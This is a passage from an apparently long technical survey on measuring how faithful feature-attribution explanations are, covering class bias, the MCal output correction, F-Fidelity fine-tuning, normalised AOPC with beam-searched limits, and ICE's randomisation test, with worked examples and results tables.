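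With many classes, the penalty can be small even when one class scores far below the rest. Suppose six of seven equally large classes average 0.6 and the seventh averages 0. Only six of the 21 pairs of classes differ, so Δ is 0.086 and the adjusted score is still 0.43. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over pairs may understate the gaps. They also recommend reporting results for each class, which is more informative than the penalty and requires no extra model runs. Another suggestion is to test each series with several replacement values that push predictions towards different classes.

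### When the relevant features are known

A class gap could also mean that explanations really are better for one class. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested this by building data in which they knew where the relevant features were. Each series was 150 points of random noise with one pattern added at a random position. The pattern was a raised level, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. In four datasets, the pattern was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0. In the other four, it was twice as long, covering 60 points instead of 30.

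The researchers evaluated three attribution methods in two ways. One was the degradation score, with zeros or random noise replacing the removed input. The other measured how well the points each method scored highest matched the location of the pattern, on a scale where random scores get 0 and a perfect match gets 1.

The two measures mostly gave higher scores to opposite classes. Location scores were higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, and more than twice as high in two of them. Degradation scores were higher for class 0 in six of the eight. The rank correlation between the two measures for individual series ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 across datasets and classes, so a series with a well-located explanation did not reliably get a good degradation score. The measures came closest to agreeing for raised levels, where both gave low scores and the classes differed less. Baer and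 colleagues suggest that the attributions there marked only the edges of the raised section, where the values jump.

The classes were equally common in the training data, so class imbalance cannot explain the gaps. Baer and colleagues also rule out classifier bias because nearly all of the networks had accuracies of at least 0.9. That is less convincing, because high accuracy on complete series, like the brain-scan model's correct prediction for the complete scan, doesn't guarantee balanced predictions when part of the input is replaced.

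The pattern's location is also an imperfect standard. It shows where the classes differ, but a network may use only part of the pattern, such as its edges. An attribution that marks only those edges would then be faithful but still get a low location score. In the four datasets where the pattern's length varied, the researchers removed 30 points from class 0 series and 60 from class 1 series, so the degradation scores of the two classes came from different amounts of removal. The other four datasets don't have this problem because the pattern always covered 60 points.

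The experiment therefore does not settle which measure is more accurate. It does show that a class with higher degradation scores is not necessarily the class whose explanations identify the right part of the input.

### Correcting the model's outputs

The remedies so far adjust a score after the model has produced its predictions. Another approach is to change the predictions. Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, which leaves the model itself alone and corrects its output when features are missing. For an input with features removed, the model produces a list *z* of raw scores, one for each class. MCal replaces it with

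$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

where *W* is a matrix and *b* a list of constants. With four classes, this amounts to only 20 adjustable numbers.

To set these numbers, the researchers run the model on complete inputs and on copies with random features removed. They then choose *W* and *b* so that the corrected output for each reduced copy assigns a high probability to the class that the model predicted for the complete input:

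$$\min_{W,\,b}\;\; \text{average of } -\ln p_{W,b}\big(\hat{y}(x)\,\big|\,x'\big)$$

Here *x* is the complete input, *x′* the reduced copy and *ŷ*(*x*) the class predicted for *x*. The function being minimised is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum. In the researchers' tests of different sample sizes, fitting took at most five seconds. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each removal rate, because the skew depends on how much of the input is removed.

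In the invented example at the start of this section, the tumour scan's rationale had log-odds of −0.5 for "tumour", and the healthy scan's had −3.5. Adding 2 to both gives 1.5 and −1.5. The probability of the correct class becomes 0.82 for each scan, and both rationales have a sufficiency of 0.87, instead of 0.43 and 1.00. The correction works because the skew only shifted the log-odds, which still differed between the two scans. If both rationales had log-odds of −2, no correction of this form could separate them.

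Temperature scaling cannot make this correction, because it never changes the predicted class, and missingness bias depends only on predicted classes.

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets:

| Type of data | Datasets | Model | Replacement for removed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Brain MRI, CheXpert (chest X-rays), BreakHis (breast tissue) | Vision transformer | Black patches |
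| Text | MedQA, MedMCQA (multiple-choice questions) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | A placeholder word |
| Tables | PhysioNet, Breast Cancer, Cardiotocography | XGBoost | Average values |

MCal often reduced missingness bias more than methods that take far more work, such as fine-tuning the model on reduced inputs or changing its architecture. Fine-tuning did best on the brain scans, where it left a bias of 0.0007, but it left 0.17 on MedQA, nearly as much as in the two-class calculation above. MCal kept accuracy about the same or improved it, including on complete inputs.

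The comparison somewhat favours MCal because it had a separate correction for each removal rate, while the fine-tuned model had to handle all rates. With a single correction for all rates, MCal usually did worse than fine-tuning. In longer training runs on the tabular data, fine-tuning sometimes beat MCal's separate corrections.

Sridhar and colleagues also computed LIME and SHAP explanations for the corrected model on the brain scans. These explanations were more sufficient than those for the original model but less comprehensive. They call comprehensiveness "sensitivity" and count the fall as an improvement, because a model that withstands the loss of its most important features is more robust. Someone who uses comprehensiveness to judge explanations would treat the same fall as a sign of worse explanations.

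Some decline is expected because of how MCal is fitted. Its target is always the class predicted for the complete input, even if the random removal deleted the decisive evidence. The fitting therefore favours corrections that keep the original class, which tends to raise both p(rationale only) and p(complement only).

MCal also leaves ordinary class bias in place. Suppose someone fits it to a comment classifier at a removal rate of 100%. Every reduced copy is then the same empty text, and the best corrected output is the share of each class among the predictions for complete comments. If 88% of those predictions are "no attack", the corrected output for "no attack" is 0.88. If the model labels a harmless comment "no attack" with a confidence of 0.99, an empty rationale would still have a sufficiency of 0.89, so researchers would need to normalise the score as well.

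### Training on reduced inputs

Fine-tuning goes further by adjusting the network's weights. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half of their patches removed at random. The retrained model's predictions mostly stayed the same when unimportant patches were removed, and the erasure test could distinguish the model's own LIME explanations from random rankings.

ROAR trains a separate model for each explanation method, removing features according to that method's rankings, so the pattern of removed features can reveal the class. Hsia and colleagues' detector used similar clues to identify a film review's class from its rationale or complement. Random removal avoids this leak because the pattern is unrelated to the class, and one retrained model can be used for every explanation method.

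*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with up to 10% removed at random, then removes at most 10% of each input in the test. If a 100-token text has a 40-token rationale, an ordinary comprehensiveness test deletes all 40 tokens. F-Fidelity would by default delete a random half of the rationale, but the limit reduces this to ten tokens. It repeats the random deletion 50 times and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. Its version of the sufficiency test deletes ten of the 60 tokens outside the rationale.

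To check whether this gives better rankings, the researchers took explanations from established methods and added more and more noise to them. If the original explanation is reasonably good, each noisier version should be worse, so the correct ranking is known in advance. They then measured how well each test recovered it. For the versions of the test that remove important features, −1 is a perfect rank correlation and +1 means that the ranking is backwards:

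| Explanation method (ResNet, CIFAR-100 images) | Ordinary removal | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | −0.60 |

For Grad-CAM, ordinary removal and ROAR both ranked the noisier explanations as better. F-Fidelity mostly got the order right.

With text there was almost nothing to repair. On SST-2 and BoolQ, ordinary removal already ranked the explanations almost perfectly. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the robustness of text models, which they tested by removing small random parts of the input and measuring accuracy (in %):

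| Model and data | Version | Nothing removed | 5% removed | 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Original | 73.2 | 56.7 | 41.8 |
| | Fine-tuned | 73.1 | 73.1 | 73.0 |
| LSTM, SST-2 | Original | 82.5 | 80.3 | 79.8 |
| | Fine-tuned | 82.7 | 80.2 | 79.2 |
| Transformer, SST-2 | Original | 80.9 | 77.3 | 73.3 |
| | Fine-tuned | 80.7 | 81.1 | 78.9 |

They conclude that simpler metrics are good enough for many text tasks. This may hold for ranking explanations of a single model, since a skew that affects all of them equally leaves their order unchanged. But it doesn't show that scores are comparable between classes. The rankings came from accuracy over the whole test set, which can hide differences between classes. The robustness test also removed at most 10% of the text, while a typical sufficiency test removes most of it.

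Because F-Fidelity removes at most 10% of the input, it also cannot test whether a rationale is enough by itself.

### Human rationales as training data

Carton and colleagues tested the full removal that F-Fidelity avoids. They compared RoBERTa's accuracy under three conditions:

| Condition | Training texts | Test texts |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Complete | Complete |
| Usual sufficiency test | Complete | Rationales only |
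| Adapted model | Rationales only | Rationales only |

The usual test combines two effects, since the model loses the information the rationale leaves out and also receives an unfamiliar kind of text. The adapted model was trained on such text, so if it does much better, unfamiliarity was probably part of the problem.

Adapting the model improved accuracy on four of the six datasets, and significantly on E-SNLI. Human rationales in E-SNLI had a sufficiency of 0.77, and the ordinary model was clearly less accurate on them than on full texts. After training on rationales, RoBERTa did better on E-SNLI than it had with full texts, so the low sufficiency didn't mean that the annotators had left out what a model needs. Rationales also helped on Movie, but accuracy on SST and WikiAttack was highest with full texts.

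Carton and colleagues distinguish a rationale's "incidental" fidelity to a model trained on complete texts from its "potential" fidelity to a model that has adapted to rationales. A rationale with low incidental and high potential fidelity contains the information needed for the task, but the original model cannot use that information when given only the rationale.

The adapted model may also have learned from the length of the rationales. E-SNLI rationales are much longer for entailment than for neutral pairs, so length is a clue to the label. A control with random words, matched in length to the human rationales, would show how much of the gain comes from this clue.

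### Which model does the score describe?

Hsia and colleagues' objection to retraining applies to all of these remedies, because the resulting score describes an altered model. For example, if a bank used one model to refuse a loan, an explanation that is faithful to a corrected copy of that model may not faithfully explain the refusal.

How serious this is depends on how much the model has changed. Carton and colleagues' adapted model is the extreme case, because it never saw a complete text in training. Its accuracy is evidence of what the rationales contain, but little evidence of how the original model made its predictions.

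Zheng and colleagues argue that fine-tuning with light random masking mostly preserves a model's behaviour on complete inputs, and ResNet's accuracy on complete images did stay almost the same. But a vision transformer's accuracy on those images fell from 50.3% to 46.9%, so its prediction must have changed for at least 3% of them. ResNet's predictions may also have changed, because new errors can cancel out corrected ones and leave accuracy the same. They also found that heavier masking during fine-tuning made the model more robust but reduced its agreement with the original model, so a version that could handle the removal of most of a text would probably differ more.

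Applying MCal only to incomplete inputs leaves predictions on complete inputs unchanged. This alone doesn't prevent misleading scores, since Hsia and colleagues' system also left predictions on complete texts unchanged and still made random rationales score well. MCal is much less able to do this because it uses only the class scores, has few adjustable parameters and is trained on random removals, so it cannot identify a particular method's rationales. It can still raise or lower the scores of all methods together, as the fall in comprehensiveness shows.

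The objection does not apply if the altered model is the one in use. Sridhar and colleagues intend the corrected classifier to replace the original, so explanations of future predictions should describe the corrected classifier.

If researchers keep the original model, its raw scores aren't automatically the right ones to use. A classifier that only receives complete texts has no established way of treating a text with gaps, so its response to one may be an accident of training. In Jain and colleagues' test, using the uncorrected responses made LIME indistinguishable from random rankings. Researchers can reduce this problem by fitting one correction with random removals before they look at any explanations, applying it to every method, and publishing the original model's scores for each class next to the corrected ones. If the correction changes which of two explanation methods scores higher,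 the comparison depended on how the model handles missing input.

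## Differences in how many features a model uses

Two models can have the same confidence on the full text and the same default on the empty text, yet get different faithfulness scores for flawless explanations. Edin and colleagues showed this with four models small enough to work through by hand. Each model takes four features, which are either present (1) or removed (0), and the input to be explained has all four present. The scores are the AOPC versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is computed by removing the most important features first and sufficiency by removing the least important first, so lower sufficiency is better throughout this section.

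### Spreading the weight

Two of the models simply add up weighted features:

$$\text{spread:}\quad 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$

$$\text{concentrated:}\quad 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

In a linear model like these, removing a feature lowers the output by exactly its weight. The weights are therefore a perfect attribution, and ranking the features by weight gives these total drops:

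| Features removed | Spread, most important first | Concentrated, most important first | Spread, least important first | Concentrated, least important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The concentrated model scores better on comprehensiveness (0.90 versus 0.75) and on sufficiency (0.35 versus 0.50), although neither explanation contains an error. Its output drops sooner because one feature has 70% of the weight.

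This matters for research on training methods meant to make models easier to explain. A method that turned the spread model into the concentrated one would raise comprehensiveness by 0.15 without improving the explanations. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on fewer features may be a good property, but they would measure it separately, with entropy. Entropy is highest when the weight is spread evenly, which gives 2 bits for four features. The spread model has an entropy of 1.85 bits and the concentrated one 1.16 bits.

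### Features that replace or need each other

The other two models combine features with logical operations:

$$\text{OR:}\quad 0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4)$$

$$\text{AND:}\quad 0.7(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \land x_4)$$

In the OR model, either feature of a pair is enough to keep that pair's contribution. In the AND model, losing either feature removes it. Neither model has weights that could serve as a correct attribution, so the researchers tried every removal order and recorded the highest and lowest AOPC. These orders reach the limits:

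| Model and limit | Removal order | Total drop after each removal | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR, highest | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 0, 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.600 |
| OR, lowest | x₃, x₁, x₄, x₂ | 0, 0, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.325 |
| AND, highest | x₁, x₃, x₂, x₄ | 0.7, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.925 |
| AND, lowest | x₃, x₄, x₁, x₂ | 0.3, 0.3, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.650 |

The highest AOPC is the best possible comprehensiveness, and the lowest is the best possible sufficiency. Even the worst ranking of the AND model's features has a comprehensiveness of 0.65, which is higher than that of the best ranking of the OR model's features.

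Real texts contain both patterns. The abusive comment with two personal attacks behaved like the OR model, and the sentence pair about the man on the couch was closer to the AND model.

Normalising by the empty-input prediction doesn't help. All four models output 1 on the full input and 0 on the empty one, so the null difference is always 1 and dividing by it doesn't change the scores.

Edin and colleagues suspect that another metric, which counts how many features must be removed to flip the prediction, also favours models that use few features. With a threshold of 0.5, the concentrated model's prediction flips after one removal and the spread model's after two.

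Explanation infidelity, one of the criteria that Shanklin and colleagues analyse, does treat the two linear models equally. It sums the attribution scores of the removed features to predict the drop in output, then averages the squared error of these predictions. The true weights predict every drop exactly, so both models get a perfect infidelity of 0. But no attribution can achieve an infidelity of 0 for the OR model. Removing x₁ or x₂ alone has no effect, so each would need an attribution score of 0, yet removing both lowers the output by 0.7.

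### Rescaling between the attainable limits

Edin and colleagues keep AOPC and instead express it as a position between the lowest and highest values that any ranking could reach for the same model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lower limit}}{\text{upper limit} - \text{lower limit}}$$

In the paper's algorithm, the best possible comprehensiveness becomes 1 and the best possible sufficiency becomes 0. The formula printed in the preprint instead subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would lower every score by 1 and put the scale between −1 and 0. The results in the paper are positive, so they follow the algorithm.

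The correction can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose that an attribution for the concentrated model swaps the two most important features. The total drops are then 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, for a comprehensiveness of 0.775. This flawed attribution still beats the perfect one for the spread model, which gets 0.75. After normalisation, the order is right:

$$\text{concentrated, flawed:}\quad \frac{0.775 - 0.35}{0.90 - 0.35} = 0.77$$

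$$\text{spread, perfect:}\quad \frac{0.75 - 0.50}{0.75 - 0.50} = 1.00$$

NAOPC also makes the null-difference correction redundant, because dividing every drop by the null difference would divide AOPC and both limits by the same number, which cancels out.

However, the distance between the limits, like the null difference, can be very small. If a linear model gives four features a weight of 0.25 each, every ranking has an AOPC of 0.625, so NAOPC is undefined. With weights of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, the limits are 0.6325 and 0.6175. An attribution that reverses this order would get a normalised comprehensiveness of 0, the worst possible score, even though the weights hardly differ.

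The model's confidence still affects the normalised score. Take a two-class model in which three words add 2, 1 and 1 to the log-odds of the predicted class, starting from 0. An attribution that wrongly ranks one of the weaker words first and the strongest word second has a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.68. Dividing the model's raw scores by 2 lowers this to 0.56, even though the relative importance of the words is unchanged.

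### Searching for the limits

The exact version of NAOPC tries all *N*! orders of *N* features, which is 24 orders for four features and about 479 million for 12. The search doesn't need that many model calls, because the output depends on which features are missing, not on the order of their removal. Twelve features have 4,096 subsets, so a program could run the model once on each and find the best and worst orders from the stored outputs. But the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so an exact search is still infeasible for texts of ordinary length.

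For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, following Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. To find the upper limit, the search goes through these steps:

1. Remove each feature on its own and record the drop.
2. Keep the *B* orders with the largest total so far, where *B* is the beam size.
3. Extend each of these by every feature that it has not yet removed, and add the new drop to its total.
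4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every feature is gone, then divide the highest total by *N*.

A second run keeps the smallest totals and finds the lower limit. Together, the runs need about *B* × *N*² model calls. For a text of 100 tokens and a beam of 5, that is 50,000 calls, compared with 100 for ordinary AOPC. With BERT on an A100 graphics processor, this took about a minute, and a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. A set of 1,000 texts of 512 tokens would therefore take about a week. Researchers can reuse the limits for every attribution method they test on the same model and texts, because the limits don't depend on the explanation.

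A narrow beam can miss the true limit when features only matter in combination. In the OR model, removing any one feature has no effect, so the first step is a four-way tie. If a beam of 1 happens to keep x₃, it will next remove x₄, because that is the only choice that lowers the output. It ends with an AOPC of 0.40 and never finds the true upper limit of 0.60. The best ranking would then have a normalised comprehensiveness of

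$$\frac{0.60 - 0.325}{0.40 - 0.325} = 3.67$$

Errors of this kind always make the range too narrow, since the search can only underestimate the upper limit and overestimate the lower one.

Edin and colleagues recommend doubling the beam size until the limits barely change for two doublings in a row. A beam of 5 was enough for most of their datasets, but AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, needed 1,000. Text length does not explain this, since AG-News texts are shorter than the Yelp reviews in the study. Edin and colleagues speculate, but did not test, that models trained on AG-News use groups of words that must all be removed before the prediction changes, as in the OR model. With a beam of 1,000, a text of 37 words (the median for AG-News) takes almost 1.4 million model calls.

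### Results for real models

The experiments covered twelve language models based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2, five datasets and eight attribution methods. For 339 short Yelp reviews, the researchers could compute the exact limits of comprehensiveness. The upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second.

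The toy models differ only in how they use features, but these real models may also differ in class bias and confidence. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.99 for a review and 0.69 for an empty input, and no partial review brings it below 0.69. Then no ranking could have an AOPC above 0.30. The paper doesn't report null differences, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.3 and 0.8 comes from differences in class bias and confidence.

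To see whether normalisation changes conclusions, Edin and colleagues ranked the models by AOPC and by NAOPC for each attribution method, and did the same for the attribution methods within each model. They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order:

| Dataset (longer texts) | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
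|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Rankings of models changed much more than rankings of methods, except for sufficiency on SNLI. The coefficient of 0.25 for AG-News is the most striking result, but it involves only three models, so swapping one neighbouring pair is enough to lower the coefficient from 1 to 0.33.

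For any single text, NAOPC ranks methods in the same order as AOPC, because both limits are fixed for that text. The small changes in the last two columns must therefore come from averaging over texts. A text with a narrow range gets more weight after normalisation, just as one with a small null difference does.

Normalisation had less effect on long texts than on short ones. Edin and colleagues suggest that models use only a few words of a long text, so most removals have no effect and dilute the differences between models' scores. For example, if each linear model received 96 more features with a weight of zero, comprehensiveness would be 0.990 for the spread model and 0.996 for the concentrated one, and the gap would shrink from 0.15 to 0.006. A gap caused by different null differences would not shrink in the same way, because every step after the important words are removed includes the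 full drop.

The paper recommends normalising whenever researchers compare models, even if the models differ only in their random starting values. This is a sensible precaution, but the experiments did not compare any models that differed only in this way.

### Studies that compare models without the limits

Edin and colleagues found eleven studies from leading machine-learning venues that compared AOPC scores across models. Some proposed new architectures or training methods, such as training for robustness, and reported that the resulting models had more faithful explanations. Others, including *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared explanations in different settings. These conclusions may be wrong, but Edin and colleagues did not recompute the scores, so nobody knows how many would change.

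Researchers have continued to compare raw scores since Edin and colleagues presented the correction at ACL in July 2025. For example, Tropeano and colleagues removed attention layers from language models and averaged raw comprehensiveness and sufficiency over the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of tokens. The attainable limits could help to explain why removing one layer from Llama-3 cut LIME's comprehensiveness on BoolQ from 0.38 to 0.09. If the upper limit also fell to about 0.10, LIME's ranking would still be close to the best possible, but if the limit stayed high, LIME's explanations probably got worse.

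Computing time may be one reason for leaving the limits out. The time for a beam search grows roughly in proportion to model size, and Llama-3 8B is about 70 times as large as BERT. A search on a single 100-token text that takes a minute for BERT would take over an hour for Llama-3.

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies explainers that break down a network's internal activity into a large dictionary of features. It reports a "normalized AOPC" and cites Edin and colleagues for it, but calculates it differently, dividing by the gap between the full and the empty output. This is the null-difference correction, which leaves all four toy models' scores unchanged. A related score in the same paper, normalised comprehensiveness with 32 features removed, reaches 1.946, although a score scaled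 to the true attainable limits could never exceed 1.

Softer removal, which blanks out parts of each token according to its importance score, creates a different problem, because the amount of input kept can depend on the attribution method. Suppose one method gives four tokens scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, while another gives them 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If the scores determine how much of each token to keep, a soft sufficiency test keeps 70% of the input for the first method and only 30% for the second. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by normalising for the expected loss of information. This makes comparisons between attribution methods fairer, whereas NAOPC mainly improves comparisons between models.

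### The upper limit is an explanation too

The removal order that reaches the upper limit is a ranking of the features, so one could present it as an explanation. A normalised comprehensiveness of 1 means an attribution scores as well as a ranking chosen purely to maximise comprehensiveness. That is a good standard only if such rankings are faithful.

Zhou and Shah asked why researchers bother with methods like LIME if they accept these metrics as measures of quality, since they could search for the best-scoring explanation directly. They ran a beam search for the ranking with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, using a RoBERTa model and sentences from film reviews:

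| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Simple gradients | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 |

These figures are for a beam size of 100. Even a beam size of 1 gave a comprehensiveness of 0.717 and took 0.38 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.75 seconds for LIME.

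A search that optimises a faithfulness metric may run into Goodhart's law, finding rankings that exploit the metric or strange reactions of the model without identifying what the model uses. Zhou and Shah tested for this in several ways. The search again did best on a metric it had not optimised, flipping the prediction after removing 25.2% of the words on average, compared with 28.1% for LIME. They also added random noise to the rankings, because a ranking that depends on a few peculiar fragments should score much worse when words change places. The search's scores fell slightly faster than the others on some metrics, but it mostly kept its lead. This is good evidence against fragile exploits, but it doesn't rule out a systematic skew, such as a model that leans towards one class whenever words are missing, because that skew would survive the noise.

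A harder test used planted evidence. Zhou and Shah gave the reviews random labels, added or replaced words to match each label, and retrained the model, which then had to rely on the planted words. They measured precision, the share of the planted words that an explanation ranked at the top:

| Planted evidence | Beam search | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One added word, both classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
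| Added sentence, one class only | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Added sentence, both classes | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Replaced common words, both classes | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

The search had its largest lead over LIME and SHAP when only one class contained an added sentence. Deleting that sentence turns the text into a typical example of the other class, and this kind of change scores well on the metrics. When both classes contain planted evidence, deletion leaves a text that resembles neither class, and the search loses its advantage. LIME and SHAP would then get a lower normalised score than a ranking that finds fewer of the planted words.

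Precision isn't a perfect standard either. A model could recognise the sentence "A total waste of time" by the word "waste" alone, and a faithful explanation would then rank the other four words low.

Zhou and Shah conclude that the search is a good explanation method in its own right, but they also point out that any explanation method can be turned into a metric by scoring other explanations on how closely they match its output. The method will always come first on its own metric. Scoring best on a metric is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness unless there is an independent reason to trust the metric. Shanklin and colleagues similarly separate how reliably a criterion measures something from whether it measures the right thing. NAOPC puts the scores of different models on a common scale, but using it assumes that AOPC is the right thing to measure.

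### Gaps that remain after normalisation

Faithfulness scores still differed between models after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, DecompX, a method that traces each token's contribution through the layers of a transformer, had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the BERT model trained on IMDB and 0.44 for the RoBERTa model trained on the same data. DecompX was the best of the eight methods, and the other seven also scored substantially lower on the RoBERTa model.

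Edin and colleagues hypothesise that this RoBERTa model fits the assumptions of attribution methods less well, particularly the assumption that features contribute independently. They say testing this would require studying the models' internal mechanisms.

The toy models show that interactions could produce such a gap. SHAP is based on Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all orders in which the features could be added. In an OR pair the first feature to arrive gets all the credit, and in an AND pair the second does, so each feature ends up with half in both cases. The Shapley values are therefore 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15 for the OR model and for the AND model. The scores of this shared attribution differ even after normalisation:

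| Model | Comprehensiveness | Normalised | Sufficiency | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| AND | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.00 |

The attribution is correct by its own definition. It scores lower because a list of four numbers can't show which features substitute for each other or depend on each other.

No ranking of the OR model's features can reach both limits. The best comprehensiveness requires x₁ and x₂ in the top two places, so their joint contribution disappears early. The best sufficiency requires one feature from each pair, because that is enough to preserve the whole output. In Zhou and Shah's experiment, the same search beat every other method on both metrics, which they take as a sign that an explanation can be optimal for both at once. That may often be true of film reviews, but it is false for the OR model, so it isn't a general rule.

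*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) identifies attention self-repair as one interaction of this kind inside transformers. Attention weights must add up to one, so when one token loses weight, the others gain it. If those tokens carry similar information, the output barely changes, and a gradient method underestimates the importance of the token that lost weight. A modified gradient calculation that accounts for such interactions outperformed existing gradient methods. This makes the hypothesis more plausible, but it doesn't explain why the RoBERTa model should be worse affected than the BERT model.

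The removal operator is another possible cause. For GPT-2 on SNLI, comprehensiveness and sufficiency were similar, so it made little difference whether the supposedly important or unimportant words were removed first. Edin and colleagues suspect this is because removed words were replaced with end-of-text tokens, and a few of these mid-sentence may be enough to disrupt the prediction. Mask tokens could cause a milder version of the same problem in the RoBERTa model.

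Two measurements would help choose between these accounts. If interactions are responsible, the effect of removing two words together should often be very different from the sum of their separate effects, and more so for the RoBERTa model than for BERT. If the mask token is responsible, the gap should shrink when researchers delete words instead of masking them.

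## Comparing a rationale with random ones

Finding the best and worst attainable rankings takes a lot of computation, and comparing a rationale with random words takes less. A researcher can run the model on the same number of words picked at random from the same text and check whether the rationale scores higher. DeYoung and colleagues included random rankings when they introduced sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but they did not include a statistical test. *ICE*, a framework by Abhinaba Basu and Pavan Chakraborty, adds one.

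### The randomisation test

ICE takes the 20% of tokens with the highest attribution scores as the rationale and measures how much of the prediction they preserve. The measure, normalised score retention (NSR), is normalised sufficiency without clipping. It uses a prompt containing only the instruction as the empty input.

Basu and Chakraborty illustrate the calculation with "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.78 for the whole phrase, 0.72 for "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone, and 0.50 for the empty prompt:

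$$\text{NSR} = \frac{0.72 - 0.50}{0.78 - 0.50} = 0.79$$

ICE then draws 50 random token sets of the same size as the rationale and computes NSR for each. The win rate is the share of these sets that the rationale beats, so beating 46 of the 50 gives 92%. ICE labels an explanation faithful if its win rate is above 60%, weakly faithful from 55% to 60%, near-random from 50% to 55%, and "anti-faithful" below 50%.

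The same random sets give an effect size and a p-value:

$$d = \frac{\text{NSR}(\text{rationale}) - \text{mean NSR of random sets}}{\text{standard deviation of random sets}}$$

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random sets that score at least as high}}{50 + 1}$$

In the example, *p* is 5/51 = 0.098. The lowest possible *p* is 1/51, or about 0.02, when a rationale beats every random set. This limit matters when researchers test many texts at once. ICE corrects for multiple tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which accepts *k* results as significant only if the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most 0.10 × *k* divided by the number of texts.

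For BERT, the researchers used 100 random sets and up to 500 texts per dataset. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/101, so with 500 texts, either no rationales are significant or at least 50 (10%) are. On SST-2, the share was 11.4% for LIME and 0% for the other three methods. The 0% is weaker evidence against those methods than it seems, because up to 49 of each method's rationales could have beaten every random set.

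### What the comparison cancels out

As long as the full input scores higher than the empty one, normalising by the empty-input prediction shifts and rescales the scores of all explanations of a text in the same way, so their order stays the same. The random sets are also explanations of that text, so the rationale beats the same ones with or without the correction, and the p-value and effect size don't change. Small null differences make normalised scores unstable, but they don't affect this comparison.

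If the empty input scores higher than the full input, NSR divides by a negative number, which reverses every comparison. For example, the harmless comment with a mild swear word gets 0.93 for "no attack", while the empty input gets 0.97. If the rationale alone gets 0.95 and a random set gets 0.94, the rationale has the higher raw probability but the lower NSR, at 0.50 compared with 0.75. Comparing the raw probabilities avoids this problem.

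The win rate also solves a problem with confidence that normalisation does not. For a two-class model, temperature scaling and switching to log-odds both preserve the order of the probabilities, so neither changes which rationale wins.

Comparing a rationale with random ones prevents class bias from making a poor rationale look good. In the invented comment classifier, a greeting had a sufficiency of 0.985 because the model predicts "no attack" by default. Most random words from the same harmless comment would score about as well, so the greeting would have no advantage. A method that highlights nothing gets a win rate of 0%, because a random set of the same size is also empty and every comparison is a tie. As with normalised sufficiency, an empty rationale gets this score even when it is the correct explanation.

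### Ties and tiny differences

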